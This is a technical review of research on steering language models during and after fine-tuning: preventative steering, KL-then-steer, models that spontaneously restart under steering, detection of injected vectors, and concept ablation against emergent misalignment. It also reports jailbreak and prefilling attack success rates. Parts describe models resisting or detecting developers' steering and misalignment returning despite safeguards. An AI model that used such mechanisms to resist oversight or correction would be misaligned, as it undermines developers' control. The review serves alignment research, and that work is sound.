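For each token, Grant and colleagues computed the cosine between v and −∂L/∂h, the direction in which changing the activation would lower the loss fastest. A positive cosine means the data push the activation towards the trait. Before any training, the average cosine was 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it, so adding the vector reversed the average push, which then pointed away from the trait.

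The chain rule explains the reversal. The vector enters at every token t, so the slope of the loss with respect to the steering strength is

dL/dα = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

When adding a little more of v would lower the loss, the slope is negative and training on the data pushes activations towards the trait. The slope is zero where the loss is lowest. At higher strengths, the vector adds more of the trait than fits the data, so training pushes activations away from the trait. Among the strengths Grant and colleagues tried, the loss was lowest at 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. At the usual strength of 2, well past the minimum, the loss was 3.968 nats, compared with 3.703 without the vector.

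They repeated the measurement for 44 combinations of vector, dataset and prompt. The summed gradient always changed sign within 0.06 of the minimum. The formula is an identity, so this agreement confirms the measurements but is not evidence for any theory of why the method works. The average cosine is only a proxy for the sum because it gives every token equal weight, and it changed sign up to 0.41 away from the minimum.

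Preventative steering can therefore protect a model while making its training data harder to predict. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to show the trait and later removes it, lowered the loss to 3.358. The two methods gave similar protection at the settings Grant and colleagues compared, even though only inoculation prompting lowered the loss.

### Where the activations end up

After training, Grant and colleagues removed the vector and projected the layer 20 activations onto the trait direction. Compared with the original model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the activations by +5.7, toward the trait, while preventative steering had moved them by −7.0, away from the trait, even though the training data was full of it.

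The formula p − α‖v‖ is linear in α, so a straight line between these two results gives the strength at which the activation would have stayed in place, about 0.9. This is close to 0.75, the strength at which the loss was lowest before training. If v had a length of about 6.35, the gap of 12.7 between the two models would mean that v was completely cancelled.

The shift also stopped growing, as expected if training is approaching a fixed point. The projection went from −22.8 to −30.2 and varied by only 0.6 in the second half of training. This balance failed at strengths of 100 and above. At a strength of 100, the projection reached −862 and the model wrote nonsense.

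Gradient measurements during training suggest that the later layers kept responding to the vector. The table gives the average cosine for the steered run, measured on 100 training sequences with the vector on and off.

| Vector | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| On | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
| Off | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |

Both readings rose by 0.0186, as they would if training had moved the activation along v without changing anything after it. With its vector on, the steered model also ended almost exactly where the ordinary model ended without one, at −0.0041. The match is weaker for other traits. For a vector that makes the model talk like a pirate, the gap between the two readings shrank from about 0.076 to 0.043, and for one that makes it write in capitals, the gap grew from 0.030 to 0.104. A cosine also doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, so even equal gaps would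 not prove equal sensitivity.

The prediction about starting points was largely correct. Grant and colleagues took a model that ordinary fine-tuning had already made malicious, with a score of 91.7, and trained it further on the same data. After training without the vector, its score was 91.4. Training with the vector at strength 2 lowered the score to about 30, close to the 33.3 that the original model reached when trained the same way. At each strength tested on both models, the reductions differed by at most 2.8 points. Inoculation prompts lowered the malicious model's score by at most 1.6 points.

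### Stronger vectors and what else they block

The trait score fell steadily with steering strength, from 91.7 without the vector to 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. To test whether steering also prevents the model from learning other things, Grant and colleagues rewrote every answer in the malicious dataset in capital letters. A selective method should block the malice but still let the model learn to write in capitals.

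| Steering strength | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

The method is fairly selective up to a strength of about 1.5. At 2.5 and above, the model hardly learns the capitals either, although the vector came from a contrast that had nothing to do with letter case. A shift purely along v would block the capitals only if v also affected letter case. Alternatively, a strong vector may disturb the later layers so much that the model adapts to it instead of learning from the data.

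The scores also depend on the system prompt. Grant and colleagues normally tested the models with the same short system prompt used in training. When they switched to Qwen's default prompt, the steered model's score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unprotected model's fell by only 6.7 points. Most of the malice that survived preventative steering therefore depended on the training prompt, and testing only with the default prompt would overstate the protection.

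### A random vector provokes resistance but gives no protection

Training shifts the model against almost any added vector that raises the loss. When Grant and colleagues added a random vector of the same length as the trait vector, the gradient opposed it even more strongly than it had opposed the trait vector. Yet the trained model kept 98% of the unprotected model's malice. With a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, rescaled to the same length, the model kept 95%.

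This result fits the simple account. With a random vector r, the weights learn h\* − αr, and removing r leaves the model shifted in a direction unrelated to malice. The result also counts against the rival explanation that the model learns to show the trait only when it detects the vector, because a random vector would work equally well as a cue.

The gradient along a trait's vector can help predict whether adding another trait's vector during fine-tuning will reduce that trait. At a strength of 5, the malice vector made the gradients along both the malice and sycophancy directions clearly negative. The sycophancy vector did this only for sycophancy, and the gradient along the malice direction was 0.007. At the same strength, adding the malice vector during training on sycophantic data reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while adding the sycophancy vector during training on malicious data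 left malice at 81.4.

### Evidence against a complete account

Position along v does not by itself determine how malicious a model is. The steered model lies 7.0 further from the trait along v than the original model, but it scores 33.3 for malice and the original scores 0. The model trained with inoculation prompts scores nearly the same, 31.6, although its activations moved 2.2 towards the trait. Fine-tuning must have taught these models some malice through changes that a projection onto v at layer 20 does not measure, such as those in other directions or later layers.

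Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient during one pass through the training data. At every layer and token, they made its component along the malice vector push the model away from the trait or towards it, or they removed the component. The table gives the resulting malice scores.

| Gradient along the malice vector | No steering | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 |
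| Forced away from the trait | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Forced towards the trait | 96.1 | 91.5 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 |

The forced signs show that pressure along v can determine whether the model learns the trait. Forcing it towards the trait on harmless data raised the model's score to 97.7 but made its answers much less coherent. This pressure explains only part of how preventative steering works, as the bottom row shows. Removing it weakened preventative steering by about 20 points, more than any change to a random direction did, but the steered model still scored 46 points below the unsteered one. The unsteered model learned the trait almost as well without any gradient along v.

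Removing the gradient along v doesn't guarantee that the activation won't change along v. The same weights are used for every token, so a weight update that lowers the loss in other directions can also move the activation along v. Some of the remaining protection could therefore still come from an opposing shift.

The weights also don't have to produce −αv exactly. To first order, they only have to produce some vector u with

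J u ≈ −α J v

where J is the Jacobian of g. Many different vectors satisfy this, since J maps some directions to almost nothing. Grant and colleagues found that steering changed the gradient mostly along one direction, which carried 65.2% of the squared size of the change. The cosine of this direction with v was only 0.254, and by their estimate at most about 8% of the total change lay along v. Training may thus have learned to offset what the vector does to the output while moving only partly against the vector itself.

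The size of the gradient shift also does not predict how well the method works. The next table compares traits and models, with the shift measured before training.

| Trait and model | Strength | Change in cosine | Score without steering | Score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.034 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.022 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | −0.053 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
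| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.075 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | −0.029 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 0.000 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Malice, Qwen3-4B | 2 | −0.042 | 90.4 | 42.2 |
| Malice, Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | −0.036 | 92.6 | 62.5 |
| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | −0.068 | 90.9 | 55.8 |

The hallucination vector produced a large shift and little protection. The Spanish vector gave full protection with no shift, partly because of the chosen strength. At a strength of around 2, the loss along this vector briefly stops rising, so the gradient along it vanishes. At strengths of 1.5 and 3, the cosine was clearly negative.

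### Adding or subtracting the vector after training

The most direct test for an opposing shift is to add the vector back after training, and two experiments have tried something similar. One used models fine-tuned on data that causes broad misalignment, which preventative steering and inoculation prompting had each prevented. When the testers restored the training conditions, including the vector, misalignment returned less in models trained with preventative steering than in those trained with inoculation prompts. The vector produced little misalignment in any of the models, even the unprotected one. But if the learned shift exactly cancelled the vector, adding the vector back should still have caused a full return of misalignment, because it would only have had to undo that shift.

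In the same setting, subtracting the vector during fine-tuning did not make the model more misaligned afterwards. The simple account predicts that it would, since the weights would learn h\* + αv.

The other experiment used a vector for a task instead of a trait. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026, *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*) computed the difference between a model's activations on reference answers and on its own answers, and applied it while the model trained on the reference answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy, measured without the vector, from 58.8% to 62.8%, averaged over three runs. Putting the vector back at test time made the model worse, although it had trained with the vector throughout.

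Chen and colleagues also found that training with the vector moved the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to it (cosine about −0.05), whereas ordinary training moved them towards it. They conclude that the weights did not learn to cancel the vector. In their view, the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers during training, which leaves the weights free to learn the rest.

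However, the cosine does not rule out the simple account, because the formula p − α‖v‖ gives zero when the vector supplies exactly as much as the data require, and Chen and colleagues used modest strengths. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, since g should have received h\* again. It may matter that the model read the tokens of the reference answer during training but reads the tokens of its own answer at test time, and the vector may be wrong for those tokens.

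A cleaner test would measure malice in Grant and colleagues' ordinary and steered models at steering strengths from, say, −2 to 4. If training had only recentred the steered model, its curve of malice against strength would have the same shape as the ordinary model's but be shifted two units towards higher strengths. A flatter curve would mean that the later layers had become less sensitive.

Fine-tuning with a steering vector added produces a different model from fine-tuning normally and subtracting the vector afterward. "Persona Vectors" (2025) introduced the first method as preventative steering and compared it with the second. The paper taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made the model hallucinate more. It then tested both methods with a hallucination vector applied at every layer, at the strength that returned hallucination to its original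 level. Subtracting the vector after ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and lowered MMLU scores. Preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left MMLU scores intact.

If the weights had learned a constant shift of −αv, both models would have behaved alike. Training can apparently apply the shift where the data reward it and leave other computations alone, while subtraction hits every token of every prompt. (Concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a direction during training, may sometimes act as preventative steering too.)

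### Data that do not elicit the trait

A developer who doesn't know which traits the data contain might add steering vectors for several of them as a precaution. The simple account implies that this changes the model even when the data are clean. In that case the original model already produces h\*, so the weights learn to move away from each trait by the full αv.

The same researchers tested this with two harmless medical datasets, one with ordinary correct answers and one with answers written by the model itself. Neither dataset made the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With preventative steering, malice stayed at zero. Sycophancy and hallucination started above zero and both fell to about zero, as predicted. MMLU scores hardly changed.

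Grant and colleagues saw the same overshoot with optimism, which was already high in the original model. The model scored 77.7 before fine-tuning, 88.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on optimistic answers, and 67.5 after preventative steering. Whether such an overshoot is desirable depends on the trait, and a trait vector can also affect other behaviours.

### Side effects on refusal

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the method also changes how models respond to harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the matching steering vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores and coherence barely changed within each series, so the usual checks would not have revealed a problem. The table gives the success rate of HarmBench attacks, along with the trait score that remained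 at strength 3.

| Trait | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
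| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where all three models still had hallucination scores above 96. An opposing shift could explain this if the vector overlaps with refusal. The vector points towards making up an answer, so a model pushed the other way may be more likely to decline. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had also weakened refusal considerably, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may have worked largely by counteracting this.

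The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed between benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench was unchanged by the end, while compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest, another safety test, rose from 42% to 59%. In Llama-3.1-8B, safety fell slightly on HarmBench and rose slightly on XSTest. The hallucination vector's results were also weaker on XSTest, where Qwen2.5-14B still complied with about 40% of unsafe prompts even though its attack success rate on HarmBench had fallen close to zero.

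Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes for sycophancy could be noise. The large drops for hallucination are less likely to be noise because they appeared in all three models. All of these measurements used harmful prompts, so they can't show whether the models also began refusing harmless requests.

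## Models trained to hold their answer while steering stays on

Developers remove the vector after preventative steering, so the trained model is used without it. In two other cases, the vector stays on and the output still ends up close to the unsteered output. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model to give its usual answers to ordinary requests under steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a large model sometimes breaks off and returns to the question while a vector is pushing it off topic, without being trained to do so.

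### The KL-then-steer objective

Stickland and colleagues wanted to steer a deployed model towards caution whenever a request looked suspicious. A classifier would pick out these requests, but it would make mistakes, and a vector strong enough to change behaviour also makes ordinary answers worse. Their method, KL-then-steer, therefore fine-tunes the model so that steering vectors change its output as little as possible on benign text. It minimises the average, over vectors v and texts x, of

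KL(P_v(· | x) ‖ P₀(· | x))

Here P_v is the next-token distribution of the model in training with v added, and P₀ is that of the original model without it.

Low-rank adapters in Llama-2-7B-chat were trained on 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of general requests, with steering vectors added at every token in layers 2 to 22. The vector for each steered batch came from contrasting sentences about a negative concept with sentences about neutral subjects such as tennis, and was multiplied by a random factor between −c and c. One batch in eight had no vector, which helped the model keep its quality when unsteered.

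To meet this objective, the model has to respond less to a whole range of vectors, at least on text like its training text. A constant opposing shift isn't enough because the random factor is negative as often as it is positive, so a shift that cancels v in one batch adds to the effect of −v in another.

### Effects on quality and on control

For the main test, Stickland and colleagues used another vector, the difference in mean activations between safe and unsafe replies to harmful requests. They measured quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 conversational questions on a scale up to 10. The table also gives success rates for a set of jailbreaks and a prefilling attack.

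| Model | Steering strength | MT-Bench | Jailbreaks | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6.53 | 20.3% | 92% |
| Original | 0.5 | 6.05 | 19.3% | 86% |
| Original | 0.75 | 4.67 | 17.6% | 74% |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 6.63 | 20.4% | 90% |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 6.43 | 17.7% | 88% |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 74% |

At strength 0.5, steering lowered the original model's quality by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20. At 0.75, the losses were 1.86 and 1.46 points, so training no longer prevented most of the loss. The vector still reduced the attacks' success about as much as before. The prefilling test has only 50 requests, so a single request changes the result by two percentage points.

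Stickland and colleagues report that their best method prevented 44% of jailbreaks. That figure is for the method combined with separate safety fine-tuning, but the table for this combination shows a smaller drop, from 20.3% to 13.5%, or about a third. Safety fine-tuning alone reached 14.3% without steering.

The same trained model also responded to a vector against sycophancy. At strength 1.5, the trained model picked the answer suggested by the user, right or wrong, 22% of the time instead of 68%. In the original model, the rate fell from 71% to 28%. MT-Bench scores fell by about 0.4 points in both models, so the training had not made ordinary answers less sensitive to this vector at this strength, although the trained model's score stayed slightly higher throughout.

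### Why the insensitivity covers only some inputs

The objective penalises every change a steering vector v causes, so taken literally it would make steering useless. Stickland and colleagues explain that steering still works on jailbreaks because these prompts differ from the general requests used in training. The Jacobian J varies with the prompt, so training can make J v small at the activations that benign text produces without pushing it to be small at the activations that jailbreak prompts produce.

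The results fit this explanation better than dilution. Larger activations would have weakened the vector on jailbreaks too, but at strength 0.75 the prefilling attack fell to 74% in both models. A direct test would be to add jailbreak prompts to the KL training and check whether the vector loses its effect on them.

An explicit filter gave a similar result. Stickland and colleagues steered the original model at strength 0.5 only on prompts that the classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged as unsafe. The model kept its full MT-Bench score of 6.53, and 20.0% of jailbreaks succeeded. KL-then-steer in effect builds a similar but rough filter into the weights. Someone who tested the trained model only on everyday questions could conclude that it resists steering, even though steering still affects its answers to harmful prompts.

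A newer method uses a training objective that specifies where the model should respond to steering and where it should not. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced one MLP with a transcoder, a wider and sparser network that imitates it, and froze the rest of the model. When a steering vector is on, the loss rewards the intended behaviour (a preference for accepting correction) and penalises changes in the replies to harmful requests. It also penalises any departure from the original model when the vector is off.

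Yu, Liu and colleagues then discarded the training vector and fitted new ones, optimised only for the intended behaviour. With these vectors, harmful requests from three unseen datasets succeeded 14.4% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 42.5% in the steered original model. In Gemma 3 12B, the rates were 12.9% and 35.0%. The protection therefore also held for new vectors, but some of the gain may come from the different perturbation, because these vectors act on the transcoder's features while those in the original model act on the residual stream.

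Side effects remain a problem for steering in general. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared methods on eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma 2 models and found that no activation method consistently had a better trade-off than prompting. For most adjustable methods, the side effects grew with the intended effect.

### Restarts under steering

McKenzie and colleagues studied resistance to steering in models that nobody had trained to resist it. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. While a model answered, they added the direction of an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature to the residual stream at every token. They set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 out of 100 for relevance.

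McKenzie and colleagues define endogenous steering resistance as a later attempt scoring higher than the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers and counted a new attempt only where the text explicitly started over, so answers that silently returned to the topic did not count. The researchers tried a broader judge for such cases, but it gave high scores to many answers in which a human rater saw little recovery.

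In one example, a feature for body positions was active while Llama-3.3-70B explained probability. Its first attempt began with standing and sitting positions and scored 0. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, which scored 75 points but still contained a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in fewer than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6% in Llama-3.3-70B, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

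Size may not be the cause of the difference. McKenzie and colleagues added the vector 41% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and 48 to 62% of the way through the other models, which left the largest model more layers to process it. They chose the earlier layer in Llama because it gave clearer results. The models also differ in family and training.

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering had less effect in larger Llama 2 models, and they suspect that the additional computation outweighs the vector's effect. This differs from the resistance McKenzie and colleagues studied, because they adjusted the steering strength to make first attempts similarly poor, which removes most differences in how strongly the vector acts at the start.

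### Recovery through generated text

A model can recover from steering without correcting any activation, because each token it produces depends on the text it has already written. After several off-topic sentences, the model becomes more likely to apologize and start again, and once it has written some on-topic sentences, further on-topic sentences become likely. This can happen even if the steering vector acts as strongly as before on every token.

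A model can correct for a perturbation within a forward pass, before it writes the next token, as in the Hydra effect, or it can recover later by responding to the text it has already written. An experimenter can distinguish the two by fixing the text and comparing the next-token logits with and without the steering vector. If the vector has its full effect on the logits but long answers still recover, the recovery depends on the text the model writes. With KL-then-steer, the vector would change the logits little on benign prompts, because the training loss compares predictions token by token on given text.

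In an earlier version of their paper, McKenzie and colleagues presented the restarts as evidence of dedicated circuits that check for consistency. An experiment added in the conference version weakens this interpretation. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for steered answers to the same prompts. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, but only about half of the steered ones did.

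So off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, and the steering makes a good second attempt harder. Unsteered models never restarted in the earlier control because their answers contained nothing to correct. In the conference summary, McKenzie and colleagues now write that the model's own off-topic text often triggers the visible restart.

They consider an internal mechanism more plausible for what follows the restart. For 447 episodes, they compared three kinds of steered continuation on a separate relevance scale. Continuations with no prefix scored 8.7, those that followed a clean on-topic passage of matched length scored 30.4, and the model's actual text after a restart scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore accounts for nearly half of the gain from 8.7 to 54.5.

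The other half could come from internal correction, or from the restart text being better context than a generic passage. Selection could also contribute, because an episode counts as resistance only if the later attempt scored higher, while the continuations of the clean passage were not selected for quality. A fairer comparison would let the model continue again from each restart phrase and score all the new continuations.

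### Removing features and adding a prompt

To look for internal causes, McKenzie and colleagues paired questions with their own answers and with answers to other questions. They found 26 sparse autoencoder features whose activity differed between the two sets, and removed those features' contributions while the model answered under steering. In a separate experiment, they left the features intact and added an instruction to stop and return to the question if the answer went off topic.

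| Condition in Llama-3.3-70B | Answers with a restart | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Self-monitoring instruction added | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Removing the selected features cut restarts by a quarter, while removing random features of similar frequency and strength did not. First attempts scored about the same in both cases, so the features matter for restarting, not just for answering. But three-quarters of the restarts remained, and about half of the 26 features were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore do not call the features a monitoring circuit.

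They repeated the ablation on 20 new questions to check that the features were not specific to the original 38. Successful recoveries fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, or by about three answers in roughly 240. Removing only the features that were more active on mismatched answers lowered the rate to 3.3%, and removing only the other features lowered it to 2.9%. These numbers are too small to rank the groups, but they don't support the idea that a few off-topic detectors account for all the recoveries.

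The features are also consistent with the model recovering by reading its own text. A model that reads its own off-topic sentences must represent the mismatch somewhere, and removing part of that representation would make the model less likely to restart. Removing the same features in the prefilling experiment, where no steering vector is present, would show whether they respond to the text or to the perturbation.

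The instruction raised the restart rate more than fourfold, but about half of restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the rate of successful recoveries only from 0.4% to 2.2%.

### What fine-tuning on corrections teaches

McKenzie and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction. For these examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers that began off topic, admitted the error and then answered the question. The loss covered only the admission and the new answer, so the model did not learn to go off topic. These examples made up 10% to 90% of the training data, and ordinary answers made up the rest.

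The steered model restarted more often when its training data contained more examples of correction, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. McKenzie and colleagues report that the rate of successful recovery peaked at 18.3%, and that it rose only because the model made more attempts.

The models in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment learned to write corrections more often, but there is no evidence that they became less sensitive to the steering vector. Fine-tuning changed the weights, but no vector was present during training, so nothing rewarded the models for counteracting one. The researchers also reset the steering strength for each trained model to keep first attempts equally poor, which hides any change in initial sensitivity. Comparing these strengths with the original model's, as fractions of the activation norm, would reveal such a change. McKenzie and colleagues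 suggest training with steering on as the next step.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found in *Steering Awareness* that training with vectors present does not produce resistance by itself. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts and raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

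Being able to report a vector did not protect these models' answers from it. Five of them answered factual questions while a vector pushed them towards a wrong answer, and all five gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than their original versions did. Part of the increase arose because strong vectors made the original models write nonsense, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

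Fonseca Rivera and Africa traced the vectors through Gemma 2 9B. Later layers gradually turned the perturbations from different concepts towards one shared direction, which the model used to report an injection. The original model already transformed them similarly, so training seems mainly to have connected an existing signal to a verbal report. They think this signal does not feed back into the computation that produces the answer. Training can therefore change how a model processes a perturbation without protecting its answers from it.

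### Protection and interference

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that resistance to steering could protect a model against someone who manipulates its activations, and that a short instruction might strengthen this protection. They add that resistance could also interfere when developers use steering to make a model more honest or less harmful, because the model cannot distinguish useful perturbations from adversarial ones.

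The measured protection is weak. Even with the instruction, about 85% of steered answers did not recover through a restart, and stronger vectors made recovery rarer by turning the output into repetitive text. An attacker with access to the activations could also generate several answers, or use any harmful instructions the model wrote before restarting.

Interference may also be limited, because developers often steer towards abstract qualities such as honesty or caution, which may produce no obvious mistake for the model to correct. McKenzie and colleagues left out the more abstract features because models have trouble recognising their effects as off topic. All the experiments used harmless, unrelated topics, so neither consequence has been tested with the kind of steering that matters most for safety.

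## Whether a removed feature comes back elsewhere after further training

Developers can remove a feature by deleting the neurons that carry it or editing the weights that produce it, so they don't have to steer the model each time it runs. Fine-tuning the model afterwards sometimes brings the removed behaviour back. Training may have undone the edit, the edit may have missed part of the feature, or the feature may have moved to other neurons, layers or directions.

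### Pruned neurons in small models

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed a concept from DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 and tracked it during retraining. They first fine-tuned each model to recognise names of people, places and organisations in news text. To find the neurons for place names, they compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on other words. They ranked all neurons by this difference, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task for up to eight epochs (passes through the data).

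Lo and colleagues used two measures to track the concept. Saliency is a neuron's position in the ranking, scaled so that the top neurons score 1. Similarity is the cosine between the average word embedding of the five words that activated a neuron most before pruning and that of the five that activate it most after retraining. They treated similarity values above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

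The table gives F1 scores for recognising names of all kinds, where 1 is perfect.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs. The share of its salient neurons in the last layer fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, the salient neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved from late layers to earlier ones.

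The evidence from DistilGPT2 is weaker. Pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the place-name neurons, so the ranking had not identified the neurons most important to this model's performance. The published tables also give inconsistent figures for the unpruned model, whose last layer holds 26% of the salient neurons in the main experiment but 7% in the random-pruning control.

Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were primed to take over the concept because they already responded to related words. One DistilBERT neuron responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" before pruning, to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after two epochs, and to a mix of old and new words after eight. They caution that the link between saliency and earlier meaning is loose. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they had become salient for place names.

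Saliency is also a relative measure, so some neurons would rank highly even in a model that had lost the concept. A high rank shows that a neuron responds differently to place names, but the model may not use that response. Researchers could test whether it does by pruning the newly salient neurons and checking whether performance collapses again.

### Ablating a concept during fine-tuning

Retraining rewarded these small models for recovering the ability that pruning had damaged. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) instead removes an unwanted concept while a model learns a task that doesn't require the concept. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

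They found directions that ordinary fine-tuning had changed, using either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, or a sparse autoencoder. They read the texts that activated each direction most and chose directions linked to themes such as crime, violence and secrecy. They then fine-tuned the model again from the start while projecting out these directions, which also blocked gradients along them. After training, they ran the model without ablation.

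Ablating selected principal components kept misalignment low. Misaligned answers were 18 times rarer than after ordinary fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and 6 times rarer in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, and both models could still write insecure code. Weaker learning doesn't explain the difference, because models trained on fewer examples were more misaligned at the same level of code insecurity. Ablating random components or the largest ones worked less well.

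Lifting the ablation made the old directions available again, but the model had learned the task without them. Training also gave it little reason to rebuild the concept elsewhere, since insecure code does not require harmful answers to other questions. (Preventative steering gets a similar result by supplying the unwanted direction during training.)

CAFT failed on some tasks where the training data contained a misleading cue. An earlier version of the work, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the method completely removed a model's reliance on links between gender and profession. It succeeded in 10 of 16 settings on a task that showed two multiple-choice questions at once and required the model to ignore one. In the later work, it failed to separate questions about subject-verb agreement from questions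 about pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate features for such closely related concepts. kh4dien and colleagues also warn that a model could still learn an unwanted concept if the ablated subspace is "leaky".

Removing too much can stop the model from learning the intended task. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and derived a subspace from the differences in activations. Projecting this subspace out throughout fine-tuning reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow kind of bad advice in its training data, with its score for this falling from 0.902 to zero.

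In a separate test, Nadaf edited the weights to keep the model from writing to the subspace. Adding the subspace's vector to the activations still caused misalignment at the same strength as before. When Nadaf re-derived the subspace from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the region the edit was meant to clear, which showed that the edit had failed and the feature had not moved elsewhere.

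### Substitute features under longer training

The clearest evidence of relocation comes from training that continued to reward a blocked behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice. At layer 20 of 32, they selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

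λ Σₖ max(0, sₖ(zₖ − zₖ⁰))²

Here zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model being trained, zₖ⁰ is its activity in the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sign sₖ is +1 for features that rise with misalignment and −1 for features that fall. The penalty is zero until training pushes a feature in the misaligned direction.

After one epoch, 40% of answers were misaligned without the penalty, compared with 21% at λ = 1,000 and 2.8% at λ = 100,000, where 12% of answers were incoherent. Misalignment gradually returned with more training, reaching about 32% after two epochs at λ = 3,000.

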